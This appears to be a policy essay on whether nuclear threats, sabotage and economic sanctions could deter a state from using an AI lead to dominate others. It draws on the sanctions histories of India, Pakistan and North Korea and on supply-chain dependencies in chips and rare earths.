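Suppose the United States demands that Kim Jong Un step down. Kim would lose 100 units by giving way and 125 in a nuclear war, so he should stand firm at any risk of war below 100/125, or 80%. The United States would gain 5 units from his removal and lose 95 in a war, so it should back down once the risk passes 5%. The size of the two economies does not enter the calculation. If AI defences cut the American loss from 95 units to 20, the United States could accept a risk of up to 20%, still far below Kim's 80%. To match him, it would have to cut the original 95-unit loss by almost 99%.

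These invented numbers apply only if both governments judge the risk correctly. If they don't, each may keep bidding because it thinks the other is about to stop, and the auction can end in a war that neither wanted.

### France and the ten cities

French strategists built a doctrine on similar reasoning. Admiral Raoul Castex wrote in October 1945 that weak nations as well as strong ones would have atomic bombs, and that having fewer would matter little because each was so powerful. According to Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne: vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024), this argument was the basis for the French idea of the "equalising power of the atom". General Pierre Gallois later developed the theory of *dissuasion du faible au fort*, the deterrence of the strong by the weak. He estimated that even on pessimistic assumptions French bombers could destroy ten Russian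 cities, and he judged that taking France would not be worth that loss.

President Charles de Gaulle said in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake", as Fried recalls in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*. Hyland (1985) stated more exactly in *French Nuclear Forces* that a weak state can deter a strong one if it can inflict damage that outweighs what the strong state would gain by conquering it.

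Suppose an attacker values the conquest of France at 30 units and each of its own cities at 20. If retaliation is certain, the threat of losing two cities is enough to deter it. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at 30%, France has to be able to destroy more than five.

Numbers matter more than Castex allowed, because deterrence depends on how many weapons would reach their targets. France had about 290 warheads in 2025 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *French nuclear weapons, 2025*). In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in the arsenal since 1992 and said France would stop disclosing the total. Fried thinks this may be a retreat from the old principle of keeping the smallest arsenal that would deter.

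The French rule is also less encouraging for a state that wants to deter a bid for superintelligence, because it relies on the prize being only France. If a successful bid is worth 100 units, as in the earlier examples, France would have to threaten at least 17 cities to outweigh it at the same 30% chance of retaliation. The chance would probably be lower, since a French president whose country was intact would have far more to lose by firing than one whose country was being overrun. At 3%, France would need to threaten more than 160 cities.

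No foreign army has invaded France since it acquired nuclear weapons, but France has also had powerful allies throughout that time, so its history can't show how much of the deterrence came from its small nuclear force alone.

### Harm without nuclear weapons

Weaker states could also hurt an AI leader in ways that do not risk their own destruction, such as attacking its computer networks. Fearon points out that a military that suspects intruders can't tell whether a failure is the enemy's work or its own fault, so it has less confidence in any complex operation. He thinks this might mildly favour peace if both sides were about equally exposed. But a state with much better AI might be able to find every intruder in its own systems while disabling its rival's systems, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. An AI leader could probably blunt cyberattacks more than any other non-nuclear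 threat, because its advantage would lie in software.

A weaker state might also attack covertly to avoid reprisals. Karl Mueller of RAND observes in the same collection that the victim of a covert attack may be unable to tell who carried it out. But harm that the leader can't connect with its own conduct gives it no reason to change that conduct.

The buildings and power lines that AI depends on look more exposed. Delaney notes that the chips are concentrated in a few places and are relatively easy to sabotage. A government could protect its data centres by putting them underground or spreading the computing across many sites, but he expects this to take a lot of time and money. A threat to punish the leader after it has won gives it that time, and by then it might have AI systems to plan these changes and a faster-growing economy to pay for them.

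A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay about AI and nuclear deterrence, adds that the owner of an AI system lost in an attack could restore it from a backup. The owner would still need chips and electricity to run the copy. The essay's author replies that a state that values its civilians remains easy to threaten, whatever happens to its machines. But he worries that a government whose industry no longer needed workers would have less reason to protect them and might take greater risks. In the terms of the auction, D would fall because the leaders had stopped caring about the damage, even if it was as great as before.

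A weaker state can also threaten to attack a neighbour, as North Korea does with Seoul and as the Soviet Union did with Western Europe in 1948. China can already threaten American forces and partners in the western Pacific with conventional missiles. An AI leader would have a better chance of stopping these than of stopping intercontinental warheads, especially if interceptors became as cheap as Pimpale thinks they might. But a partner across a narrow strait or border would have little warning, and defences cannot change how close Seoul is to North Korea. The threat is weakened because most of the harm would fall on people who did not make the bid for dominance. American leaders might value a foreign city less than one of their own, and the threatened country might turn to the United States for protection.

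Other governments could refuse the leader access to bases, ports, minerals and factories. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) predicts that AI labour will be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are outside the United States. A refusal would therefore hurt most in the first years, before the leader had built enough machines to do without foreign resources.

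A population can also make itself very hard to rule. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States had an unquestionable technological lead over both Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both. Neither had nuclear weapons. AI might change this by letting an occupier replace soldiers with machines and so lose few lives in a long war. It would help less with persuading the population to accept the occupier's government.

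Fearon worries most that AI will help terrorists and other small groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. Such groups could do terrible harm to a dominant state, but a government can't use attacks it doesn't control as a threat, because it can't promise to hold them back.

### Deterring conquest and deterring dominance

A nuclear force that protects its owner from conquest may still be no use for punishing a rival that gets ahead. North Korea's weapons may have helped keep the Kim family in power, but they did not stop South Korea from becoming vastly richer and remaining an American ally.

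Goldstein and Salib apply this distinction to AI. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten American survival and a threat to use them would not have been credible. They argue that if China won the AI race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its territory but probably could not threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. It would lose "the power to police the globe". They expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to start more proxy wars, since it could win them with little risk of nuclear war.

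Cold War strategists called a version of this problem the stability-instability paradox. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel safer fighting smaller ones. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists it among the Cold War debates that are still useful for thinking about AI.

The auction rule gives the same result. Suppose the United States uses its AI lead to take over North Korea's main export market, which is worth 5 units to each country. If Kim accepts the loss, he keeps everything else, so a nuclear war would leave him 120 units worse off than giving way. The highest risk of war he should accept is 5/125, or 4%, compared with the 80% he would have accepted if his own survival were at stake. The United States would still accept 5%, so he no longer has the advantage.

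The leading state could exploit this by taking what it wanted in small steps, which strategists call salami slicing. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States building overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan while using propaganda to convince Chinese elites that a war over the island would be unwinnable and humiliating. The United States could also use small, deniable attacks to slow China's industry and research.

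Suppose dominance over China is worth 100 units and a Chinese nuclear attack would do 400 units of harm. If the United States tried to take everything at once and China was 50% likely to fire, the expected harm would be 200 units and the attempt would not be worth making. If the United States instead divided the same prize into ten steps worth 10 units each, and each step had a 1% chance of provoking an attack, the expected harm of each step would be 4 units, so each would be worth taking. The chance of a nuclear attack over all ten steps would be a little under 10%.

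The plan depends on the chance of an attack at each step, which nobody can measure. If that chance is 3% instead of 1%, the leading state loses 12 units per step on average and should never begin. The essay concedes that it is very hard to predict when a government would resort to nuclear weapons, since this may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour. It says a superhuman AI might be able to predict or manipulate a leader's decisions, but that a leader with good AI advisers would probably resist manipulation.

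A weaker state can use this uncertainty. Fried explains that France deliberately leaves undefined the "vital interests" it would use nuclear weapons to protect, so that an adversary can't calculate how far it can safely go. If an adversary misjudges the limit, the French president can order a single nuclear strike as a warning. But ambiguity works best for interests that others can believe are vital. Fried notes that Macron's 2026 speech gave Poland and the Baltic states no firmer guarantee than they already had. Diploweb's *Nuclear deterrence* likewise concludes that nuclear weapons alone can't deter every conflict, because the threat must be proportionate to the stakes.

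The leader may not have to do anything that looks like an attack. Forethought describes how a country could come to dominate the world economy without breaking any international norm. Once AI and robots can do most work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, so larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. A country or trading bloc that began with more than half of world output could eventually produce over 99% of it. Forethought calls its essay speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect such an acceleration, and that other countries might keep up by copying the leader's technology. But if one country did pull ahead this way, China would have no single act to point to as justification for nuclear war.

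A weaker state that waits to act could lose leverage. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies under thousands of assumptions. In some runs the leader's advantage shrank as technology spread, and in others it compounded until the follower could no longer compete. Where it compounded, the follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small. Sytsma modelled economic policy, not threats of war, and assumed that AI could fully replace human labour. If the pattern also holds for threats, a weaker state would have the most leverage early, before the leader had done much to provoke it.

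### Would dominance without conquest be decisive?

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advances in AI could rupture the balance of power. Fearon replies that the balance of power matters much less than it did before 1945. He accepts that an AI leader might seize marginal territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones, but denies that it could take over a nuclear-armed country or force one to give up something vital.

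This argument is persuasive about conquest if enough weapons survive and can reach their targets, but it is less persuasive as a claim that dominance would not matter. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China will keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry, but that Russia, which has almost none, will decline until its government is vulnerable to collapse. The Soviet Union fell apart with its nuclear arsenal intact, and the essay suggests that the cost of competing with a richer rival contributed. On this view, nuclear weapons only give a state more time, and a state without advanced AI can't use that time to protect its weapons better.

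North Korea is a counterexample, because it fell far behind its neighbours decades ago and still has its government and its weapons. But it relies on imports from China, including food, so Chinese support may have helped it survive, along with its missiles. If Russia depended on Chinese AI, it might survive similarly, but with less freedom to act against China's wishes.

Fearon's argument also covers only nuclear powers, and most countries have no nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without their own frontier AI could permanently lose the ability to compete in world markets and politics. An AI leader might bring many of them under its influence without confronting a nuclear rival. 80,000 Hours quotes Winter-Levy calling nuclear deterrence a key check on even very advanced states. It does limit what nuclear powers can do to each other, but it gives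 other countries little protection.

Nuclear retaliation would therefore reduce what a government could gain from a bid for dominance more than it would punish a successful bid. Suppose full dominance is worth 100 units to the United States, and 40 of those depend on controlling China and Russia directly. If Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons rule out direct control, the bid is still worth 60 units, which the United States can gain without invading anyone. If Fearon is right that influence without conquest is worth much less, perhaps 20 units, a milder punishment would be enough to deter the bid. In either case, the punishment would have to come mostly from something other than nuclear weapons.

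## What became of the sanctions on India, Pakistan and North Korea after their nuclear tests?

Economic sanctions are the most familiar non-nuclear punishment. Governments imposed them on India and Pakistan in May 1998, and on North Korea from October 2006, for testing nuclear weapons. All three still have their weapons. The United States lifted its test-related sanctions on India and Pakistan after just over three years. The United Nations sanctions on North Korea remain in force two decades later, but Russia, which voted for them, now breaks them by employing North Korean workers and buying North Korean arms.

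### India and Pakistan

According to the Arms Control Association, Congress adopted the Glenn Amendment in 1977, two decades before India and Pakistan's tests of 1998. The amendment bars American aid to any country that explodes a nuclear device, apart from the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. India began testing on 11 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions two days later. He imposed them on Pakistan on 30 May, the day of its last test.

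According to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for American lawmakers, the law required the president to end all aid except food and humanitarian help, stop arms sales and military financing, and deny most credit from the government and American banks. He also had to restrict exports of some technology and oppose loans from international lenders such as the World Bank. These measures fell far short of an embargo, because most ordinary trade could continue. Several other trading partners of India and Pakistan imposed their own sanctions. In June the UN Security Council called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons but imposed no sanctions.

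Congress began to loosen the American sanctions within weeks. The sanctions had cut off government credit for farm exports, and Pakistan was a substantial buyer of American wheat. On 14 July, about six weeks after the sanctions on Pakistan began, Clinton signed a law exempting that credit. In October Congress let him waive most of the other non-military sanctions for a year, and he restored some lending and support on 7 November. In *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998), the White House described this as a response to "positive steps" by both governments. Both had declared that they would not test again, but neither had agreed to give up its weapons. Neither has announced a test since.

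A year later Congress made the waiver power permanent and extended it to the military sanctions. Clinton then lifted more restrictions for India than for Pakistan, where General Pervez Musharraf had just seized power. Pakistan also faced separate aid bans because of the coup and the country's unpaid debts to the United States.

By the middle of 2001, officials under President George W. Bush were hinting that they wanted to end the sanctions on India and, to a lesser extent, on Pakistan. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States urgently needed Pakistan's help in neighbouring Afghanistan. On 22 September, Bush lifted all the remaining test sanctions on both countries. Two days later, the American ambassador agreed to reschedule $379 million of Pakistan's debt, which cleared the arrears, and in October Congress allowed the president to waive the ban that followed the coup. The administration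 put together a $600 million aid package for Pakistan, and in its budget for 2003 it requested $50 million in military financing each for India and Pakistan.

The economic damage from these sanctions is hard to measure. India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, said in September 2001 that, apart from certain defence supplies, "sanctions had no meaning" for the Indian economy. He had good reason to play down the damage, and the Arms Control Association notes that India was the World Bank's largest borrower, so American opposition to new loans probably cost it something. Pakistan's economy was much more fragile. In 2001 it owed $32 billion abroad and spent 60% of government revenue servicing its debts, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). But most of that debt predated the sanctions, and Pakistan's economic weakness had not stopped it from testing 17 days after India.

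In 2008 India gained a larger concession, the reopening of civilian nuclear trade. The United States had restricted that trade since India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974. Exporters of nuclear technology had responded to the explosion by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules barred most sales to countries that kept some nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. In July 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume the trade. India promised to let inspectors into the reactors it designated as civilian and repeated its pledge not to test. At American urging, the suppliers made an exception for India in September 2008, and Congress approved the bilateral agreement a few weeks later. India kept its weapons and the reactors that served them, and ten years after punishing it for its tests, the United States was helping it buy reactors and uranium.

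### North Korea

The UN Security Council imposed the sanctions on North Korea, so they bind every UN member. The Council added to them repeatedly over 11 years.

| Date | What had just happened | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and on supplying luxury goods or nuclear and missile technology |
| June 2009 | Second test | Wider arms embargo, more cargo inspections, a panel of experts to monitor compliance |
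| March 2013 | Third test | Tighter financial controls |
| March 2016 | Fourth test | Limits on coal and iron exports, inspection of all cargo |
| November 2016 | Fifth test | Annual cap on coal exports |
| August 2017 | First tests of intercontinental missiles | Complete bans on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports, cap on fuel imports, no new permits for workers abroad |
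| December 2017 | Another intercontinental missile test | Lower fuel cap, bans on exports of food and machinery, all workers abroad to return within two years |

Before 2016, UN Security Council sanctions mainly targeted North Korea's weapons programmes and luxury goods for its leaders. Later sanctions covered most of the country's exports.

The sanctions on North Korea seem to have hurt its economy. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates that the North's economy produced 38.26 trillion won ($26.6 billion) in 2025, according to Herald Business' *North Korea's economy grows at 3%-plus rate for 3rd straight year*. After adjusting for prices, that is only 1.4% more than in 2017. An economy growing at 2% a year would have expanded by 17% over the same period. North Korea also held back growth by closing its borders in 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and any estimate for such a secretive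 country is uncertain.

North Korea's behaviour in negotiations also suggests that the sanctions put it under pressure. When Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to close nuclear facilities at Yongbyon in return for relief from the parts of the 2016 and 2017 sanctions that hurt the civilian economy. Trump refused, and the talks collapsed.

Russia then gave Kim another way to earn money. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia needed ammunition, workers and eventually soldiers, and North Korea could supply all three. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel while China abstained, and the panel shut down the following month. In June Russia and North Korea signed a treaty promising each other military help. The North Korean economy has grown by more than 3% in each of the past three years, and a Bank of Korea official attributes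 much of the latest growth to arms exports, Russian tourists and other cooperation with Russia.

In October 2024, 11 governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace the panel. The MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 people from North Korea (the DPRK) were still working abroad, years after the 2019 deadline for sending them home. Some build military drones in Russia, which gives North Korean workers student visas to pass them off as students. The workers earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025.

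The Bank of Korea puts North Korea's goods exports that year at $470 million, led by feathers, wigs and toys. The forbidden labour trade therefore brought in about as much as recorded exports, and perhaps considerably more. The MSMT's estimates vary widely and come from governments that want stricter enforcement, but even the lowest implies a large breach.

UN sanctions on North Korea remain legally in force. In November 2026 the Security Council's sanctions committee was still amending its list of targets, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). The United States, Australia and the European Union had also recently imposed their own new sanctions. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that sanctions would "never work", as The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang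 sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports.

### How the penalties wore away

Part of the trouble was that a government can stop testing and even dismantle its bombs, but its scientists still know how to build them. Asking a country to surrender something it has built and may regard as essential to its survival is also harder than asking it to forgo something it does not have. Clinton could get India and Pakistan to promise not to test again much more easily than he could get them to reverse what they had done, and he accepted the promises as progress.

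Countries that imposed sanctions also came to need help from the countries they were punishing, as American policy towards Pakistan shows over more than 20 years. In 1979, President Carter found that Pakistan was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant, which made it ineligible for American aid. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States came to rely on Pakistan to help arm the Afghan resistance. From 1982, presidents waived the restriction so that Pakistan could receive aid.

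In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which made aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying every year that the country did not have a nuclear explosive device. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) records that President George H. W. Bush could not do so in October 1990. The last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before. Most aid then stopped. Congress exempted most economic assistance in 1995, but military aid did not resume until 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan again. Pakistan's nuclear programme continued throughout. Apart from the automatic sanctions of 1998, changes in American aid followed the need for Pakistan's help more closely than they followed what Pakistan did about its weapons.

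American exporters gradually weakened the sanctions. Wheat growers faced an immediate loss of sales, since Pakistan could buy wheat from other countries, while any benefit from discouraging nuclear weapons was spread across the whole world and might not appear for years. Members of Congress from farming states were therefore the first to seek exemptions. Each exemption could be reasonable on its own, since a ban on wheat credit was unlikely to disarm Pakistan, but other governments could see from the exemptions as a whole how long the United States would keep sanctions in place.

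Russia did the most damage to the sanctions on North Korea when it vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that reported breaches. The panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, so Russia could end it alone. The main sanctions remain formally in force because they have no expiry date, and repealing them requires a new resolution, which the United States can veto. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) can still publish evidence of breaches, but it has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. It estimates that those two countries host about 98% of the North Korean workers abroad.

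As governments lose hope of reversing a nuclear programme, they start looking for ways to live with the weapons. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has proposed easing sanctions on North Korea in return for a freeze on its nuclear and long-range missile programmes. He called the sanctions "not particularly effective anyway". The Jerusalem Post's *South Korea urges Donald Trump to ease North Korea sanctions* reports that he also cited South Korean assessments that the North can now make 10 to 20 more nuclear weapons a year. If so, a freeze would be valuable, but North Korea would get relief while keeping the weapons that prompted the sanctions.

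The United States has not formally accepted this. In autumn 2026 it joined South Korea and Japan in reaffirming the goal of "complete denuclearisation", according to The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype*, although Trump had earlier called North Korea "sort of a nuclear power". Trump left Asia in November without meeting Kim. Kim has less reason to bargain than he had in Hanoi, because Russia now gives him some of what he had hoped to get from sanctions relief.

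### The governments that never started

These three cases may give a misleading picture, because they leave out countries that gave up on nuclear weapons to avoid being punished. Nicholas Miller makes this argument in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). If the threat of sanctions is credible, rational leaders whose countries would suffer badly from them never start a nuclear weapons programme. The United States then imposes sanctions only on the countries best able to endure them, so the sanctions usually fail.

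Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, and the threat of sanctions persuades 16 to drop the idea. The other four go ahead, suffer sanctions and keep their programmes. A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would count four failures and no successes, though the threat worked in 80% of cases. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the threat helps determine which cases they see.

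Someone could use this argument to excuse any number of failures, so it needs a test that does not depend on finding governments that secretly changed their minds. Miller's test relies on the threat having become credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law and the United States began to impose them regularly. If the threat worked, countries that depended on the United States for trade and security should then have become less likely to start nuclear programmes, while insulated countries carried on as before. Miller examined a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. He concludes that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred countries from starting programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way.

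Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of Miller's research. It says the later starters were Iran and Iraq, neither of which depended much on the United States. South Korea and Taiwan had already begun programmes but gave them up to protect their ties with Washington, even though they faced serious threats from their neighbours.

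South Korea and Taiwan look like exceptions to Miller's finding that sanctions do not stop existing programmes. A possible explanation comes from his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, which argues that a credible threat can halt a programme if the country depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of sanctions when it began. Such a government may reconsider because it has learned something new, whereas one that expected sanctions and went ahead has already decided that it can bear them.

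Specialists who reviewed Miller's later book largely accepted that American sanctions had restrained the spread of nuclear weapons. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), Matthew Fuhrmann writes that the book implies there would otherwise be far more than nine nuclear powers. But the reviewers question how much credit sanctions deserve. Julia Macdonald points out that suppliers began to restrict sales of nuclear materials through the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s, about when the American threat of sanctions became credible. Some governments may have decided against a bomb because it had become harder to build. Andrew Coe argues that the Soviet Union deserves more of the credit, because the two superpowers worked together to keep nuclear weapons from both sides' friends.

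Countries that depend on the United States for security also have less need for a bomb of their own, because they often have its protection. When the United States threatened South Korea and Taiwan, it put that protection at risk as well as their trade. Their restraint is good evidence that the United States could deter a nuclear programme by threatening its whole relationship with a partner, but weaker evidence that economic sanctions alone would have been enough.

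India exploded its first device in 1974, and Pakistan had started its programme by then, so both programmes began before the American threat was fully credible. They are therefore not evidence against Miller's claim, which is about countries that had yet to start. But the United States had also specifically threatened, in the Glenn Amendment, to punish testing, and India and Pakistan both tested in 1998, when that threat was clear, automatic and 21 years old. The threat had probably lost some of its force against Pakistan, because the United States had already been withholding military aid for eight years and could not threaten to withdraw it again.

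North Korea had little American trade or protection to lose, so it fits Miller's description of an insulated country. It depended far more on China, its main trading partner. Even so, its success in building a nuclear arsenal puzzled scholars, and Miller co-wrote an article on why most theories had failed to predict it.

More recently, Western governments warned President Putin that sanctions would cripple the Russian economy if he invaded Ukraine, and he invaded anyway. In *There Is No Nuclear Sanctions Option*, Drezner attributes this partly to the vagueness of the warning, since the United States could not say in advance exactly what it would do. Vagueness can't fully explain such failures, because the Glenn Amendment spelled out its penalties and still failed. Putin, like the leaders of India and Pakistan, may have wanted his goal enough to accept the punishment.

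### Threatening a penalty and keeping it up

A government that expects sanctions to wear away will discount them before it acts. Suppose sanctions would cost it x units for every year they lasted, and after each year there is a chance r that the punishers lift them. The expected total harm is

C = x / r.

If sanctions do 10 units of harm a year and have a 10% chance of ending after each year, the expected harm is 100 units. If the chance is 40%, the expected harm falls to 25. Against a prize worth 50 units, the first threat would deter and the second would not, even though both would begin with the same sanctions. Sanctions do more harm each year to a more dependent country, so it is less likely to defy a threat because it doubts the punishers' patience. This may be why Taiwan gave way to a threat from the United States, even though the United States repeatedly changed its mind about punishing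 Pakistan.

As long as a threat of sanctions works, the United States gives up almost nothing, because it never has to impose them. After a test, it has to give up exports and cooperation every year, with little prospect of reversing what has happened. The best remaining reason to continue may be to warn other countries. The sanctions on North Korea have been of some use in this way, because any government considering a bomb can see that the North lost most of a decade's growth. But every country that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons benefits from the warning, while the country that enforces the sanctions bears the losses, so each has a reason to leave enforcement to the others.

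Bell and colleagues (2023) attribute the success of American nonproliferation policy to material power and domestic political consensus. Power makes the penalties severe, and consensus leads other governments to expect that the next president and Congress will maintain them. The United States had far more power than Pakistan in 1998, but the consensus behind sanctions on Pakistan began to weaken over wheat exports less than two months after its nuclear tests.

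Refusing ever to lift sanctions would not solve the problem, because a target that expects no relief has no reason to make concessions. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful when a country agrees to a deal. But if punishers lift sanctions without getting much in return, the next government will expect the same treatment. Tying relief to a definite concession can reduce this risk, because it shows that the target had to give something up. When Clinton eased the sanctions in November 1998, he could cite the promises not to test again. When Bush lifted the rest in September 2001, the law required him to certify only that keeping them was not in America's national security interests.

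## Could sanctions hurt an economy that leads in AI?

Nuclear weapons gave India, Pakistan and North Korea security but hardly any wealth, so they did little to help those countries' economies withstand sanctions. A country that led in AI might gain both. Its economy could grow while the sanctions lasted, and it could learn to make some of what other countries refused to sell. Those countries would also lose more by cutting off trade, because many of their companies might depend on the leader's AI. American wheat growers won an exemption from the sanctions on Pakistan within about six weeks, and a foreign bank that ran on American AI would have a stronger reason to seek an exemption from sanctions on the United States.

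The earlier formula for the expected harm of sanctions, C = x / r, assumed that they hurt as much in every year they lasted. Suppose instead that they do x units of harm in the first year, and that each year the leader finds replacements for a share s of what it still lacks. If r is again the chance that the punishers lift the sanctions after each year, the expected harm becomes

C = x / [1 − (1 − r)(1 − s)].

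Suppose sanctions do 10 units of harm in the first year (x) and future harm is discounted by 10% a year (r). If the target country never replaces what it has lost, the total harm is 100 units. If it replaces 30% of what is still missing each year, the total falls to 27 units, about three-quarters of it in the first three years. To outweigh a prize worth 50 units, the sanctions would then have to do more than 18.5 units of harm in the first year, compared with more than 5 if the country replaced nothing.

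### What the leader would still have to buy

No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. If the United States led in AI, a chip embargo against it would need Taiwanese and Dutch help. Taiwan relies on American protection and ASML on American parts, so neither would be likely to join.

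The United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports. If China led in AI, the United States would therefore have fewer chip sales left to threaten to cut off. But Chinese companies can still rent American chips in other countries, and losing that access would hurt. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

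An embargo would stop the leader from buying more chips, but the ones in its data centres would keep working. Replacing the foreign factories would take years at present speeds. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips. If design had taken one of those four years, an AI that did it instantly would have saved only that year. Replacing ASML's chipmaking machines would probably take longer, because they depend on thousands of specialised suppliers.

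If the United States leads in AI, its main weakness is minerals. In 2024 China supplied 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in power electronics and radar, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals needed for strong magnets, electric motors and many weapons. China accounts for about 69% of rare-earth production and 85% of processing, according to a Turkish news report, Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*. A market commentary reposted by Freedom Bunker, *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), gives a higher figure for refining, 91%, and puts China's share of magnets at 94%.

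President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up in rare earths within 10 months. The commentary calls this too optimistic and predicts that China will dominate the supply chain until at least 2030. A year earlier, Tom's Hardware had predicted that no Western replacement for Chinese gallium, germanium or antimony would reach a large scale within 12 months. AI might shorten the wait by rediscovering refining methods that Chinese companies keep secret, but someone would still have to build the plants. A country leading in AI that expected an embargo could also stockpile these minerals, since it needs only small quantities of most of them.

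Data centres also need a lot of electrical equipment. The United States imports most of its large power transformers, often from friendly countries such as South Korea, and buyers commonly wait two years or more for one. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. Losing these supplies would slow the construction of new data centres but would not shut down existing ones.

An AI leader would probably use robots to replace foreign goods, but many of those robots also come from abroad. China made 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, and it will require licences to export some advanced models from 29 December, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*. The market is still small because most buyers are researchers rather than factories. Parts may matter more than finished robots. UA.News' *China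 to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that in 2025 a set of actuators, the parts that move a humanoid's limbs, cost about $22,000 from China and $58,000 from elsewhere. At those prices, a million robots without Chinese actuators would cost an extra $36 billion. An AI leader could probably afford that, but it might not find enough suppliers outside China to make a million sets.

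Lost markets are easier to survive. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* reported in November 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to almost nothing within a few years. Nvidia was still the world's most valuable company at the time. Other companies might suffer more. In a 2026 US-China Business Council survey, 95% of responding American companies called their Chinese operations important to their global competitiveness, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in the state-run Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Companies that join such a council probably value China more than most do. AI can't create foreign customers, but a country that makes more at home needs less export income to pay for imports.

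Financial sanctions would hurt the United States less than China, whichever country led in AI. The United States issues the dollar, the main currency of world trade and finance. Foreign governments could sell their American bonds, but this would lower the price of the bonds they still held, and the Federal Reserve could buy what they sold. China keeps much of its wealth in other countries' currencies, and its official reserves exceed $3 trillion. Foreign governments could freeze some of those reserves, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022.

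### The bargain of November 2025

The United States and China have recently tested how much they can hurt each other. In December 2024 China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, soon after President Biden tightened restrictions on chip technology. In April 2025 China required licences to export seven rare earths after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs.

The dispute then escalated. On 30 September 2025 the US Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced much broader controls. Companies outside China would need Chinese permission to export any product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the product's value. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. At the end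 of October he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce at a meeting in Busan, South Korea.

| | Conceded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suspended the Affiliates Rule and measures against Chinese shipping for a year; cut one set of tariffs by 10 percentage points; dropped the planned 100% tariff | Its ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips |
| China | Suspended the October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year; suspended retaliatory tariffs; agreed to end investigations of American chip companies and buy more soybeans | Licences for the seven rare earths; its ban on mineral exports for American military use |

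The White House's account of the deal, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), claims more than this, describing China's promise of general licences as the "de facto removal" of the controls imposed since 2023. But Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, a Romanian report, notes that the April licensing rules stayed in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund likewise told Voice of America, in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), that the later extension was not "an elimination of China's export-control regime".

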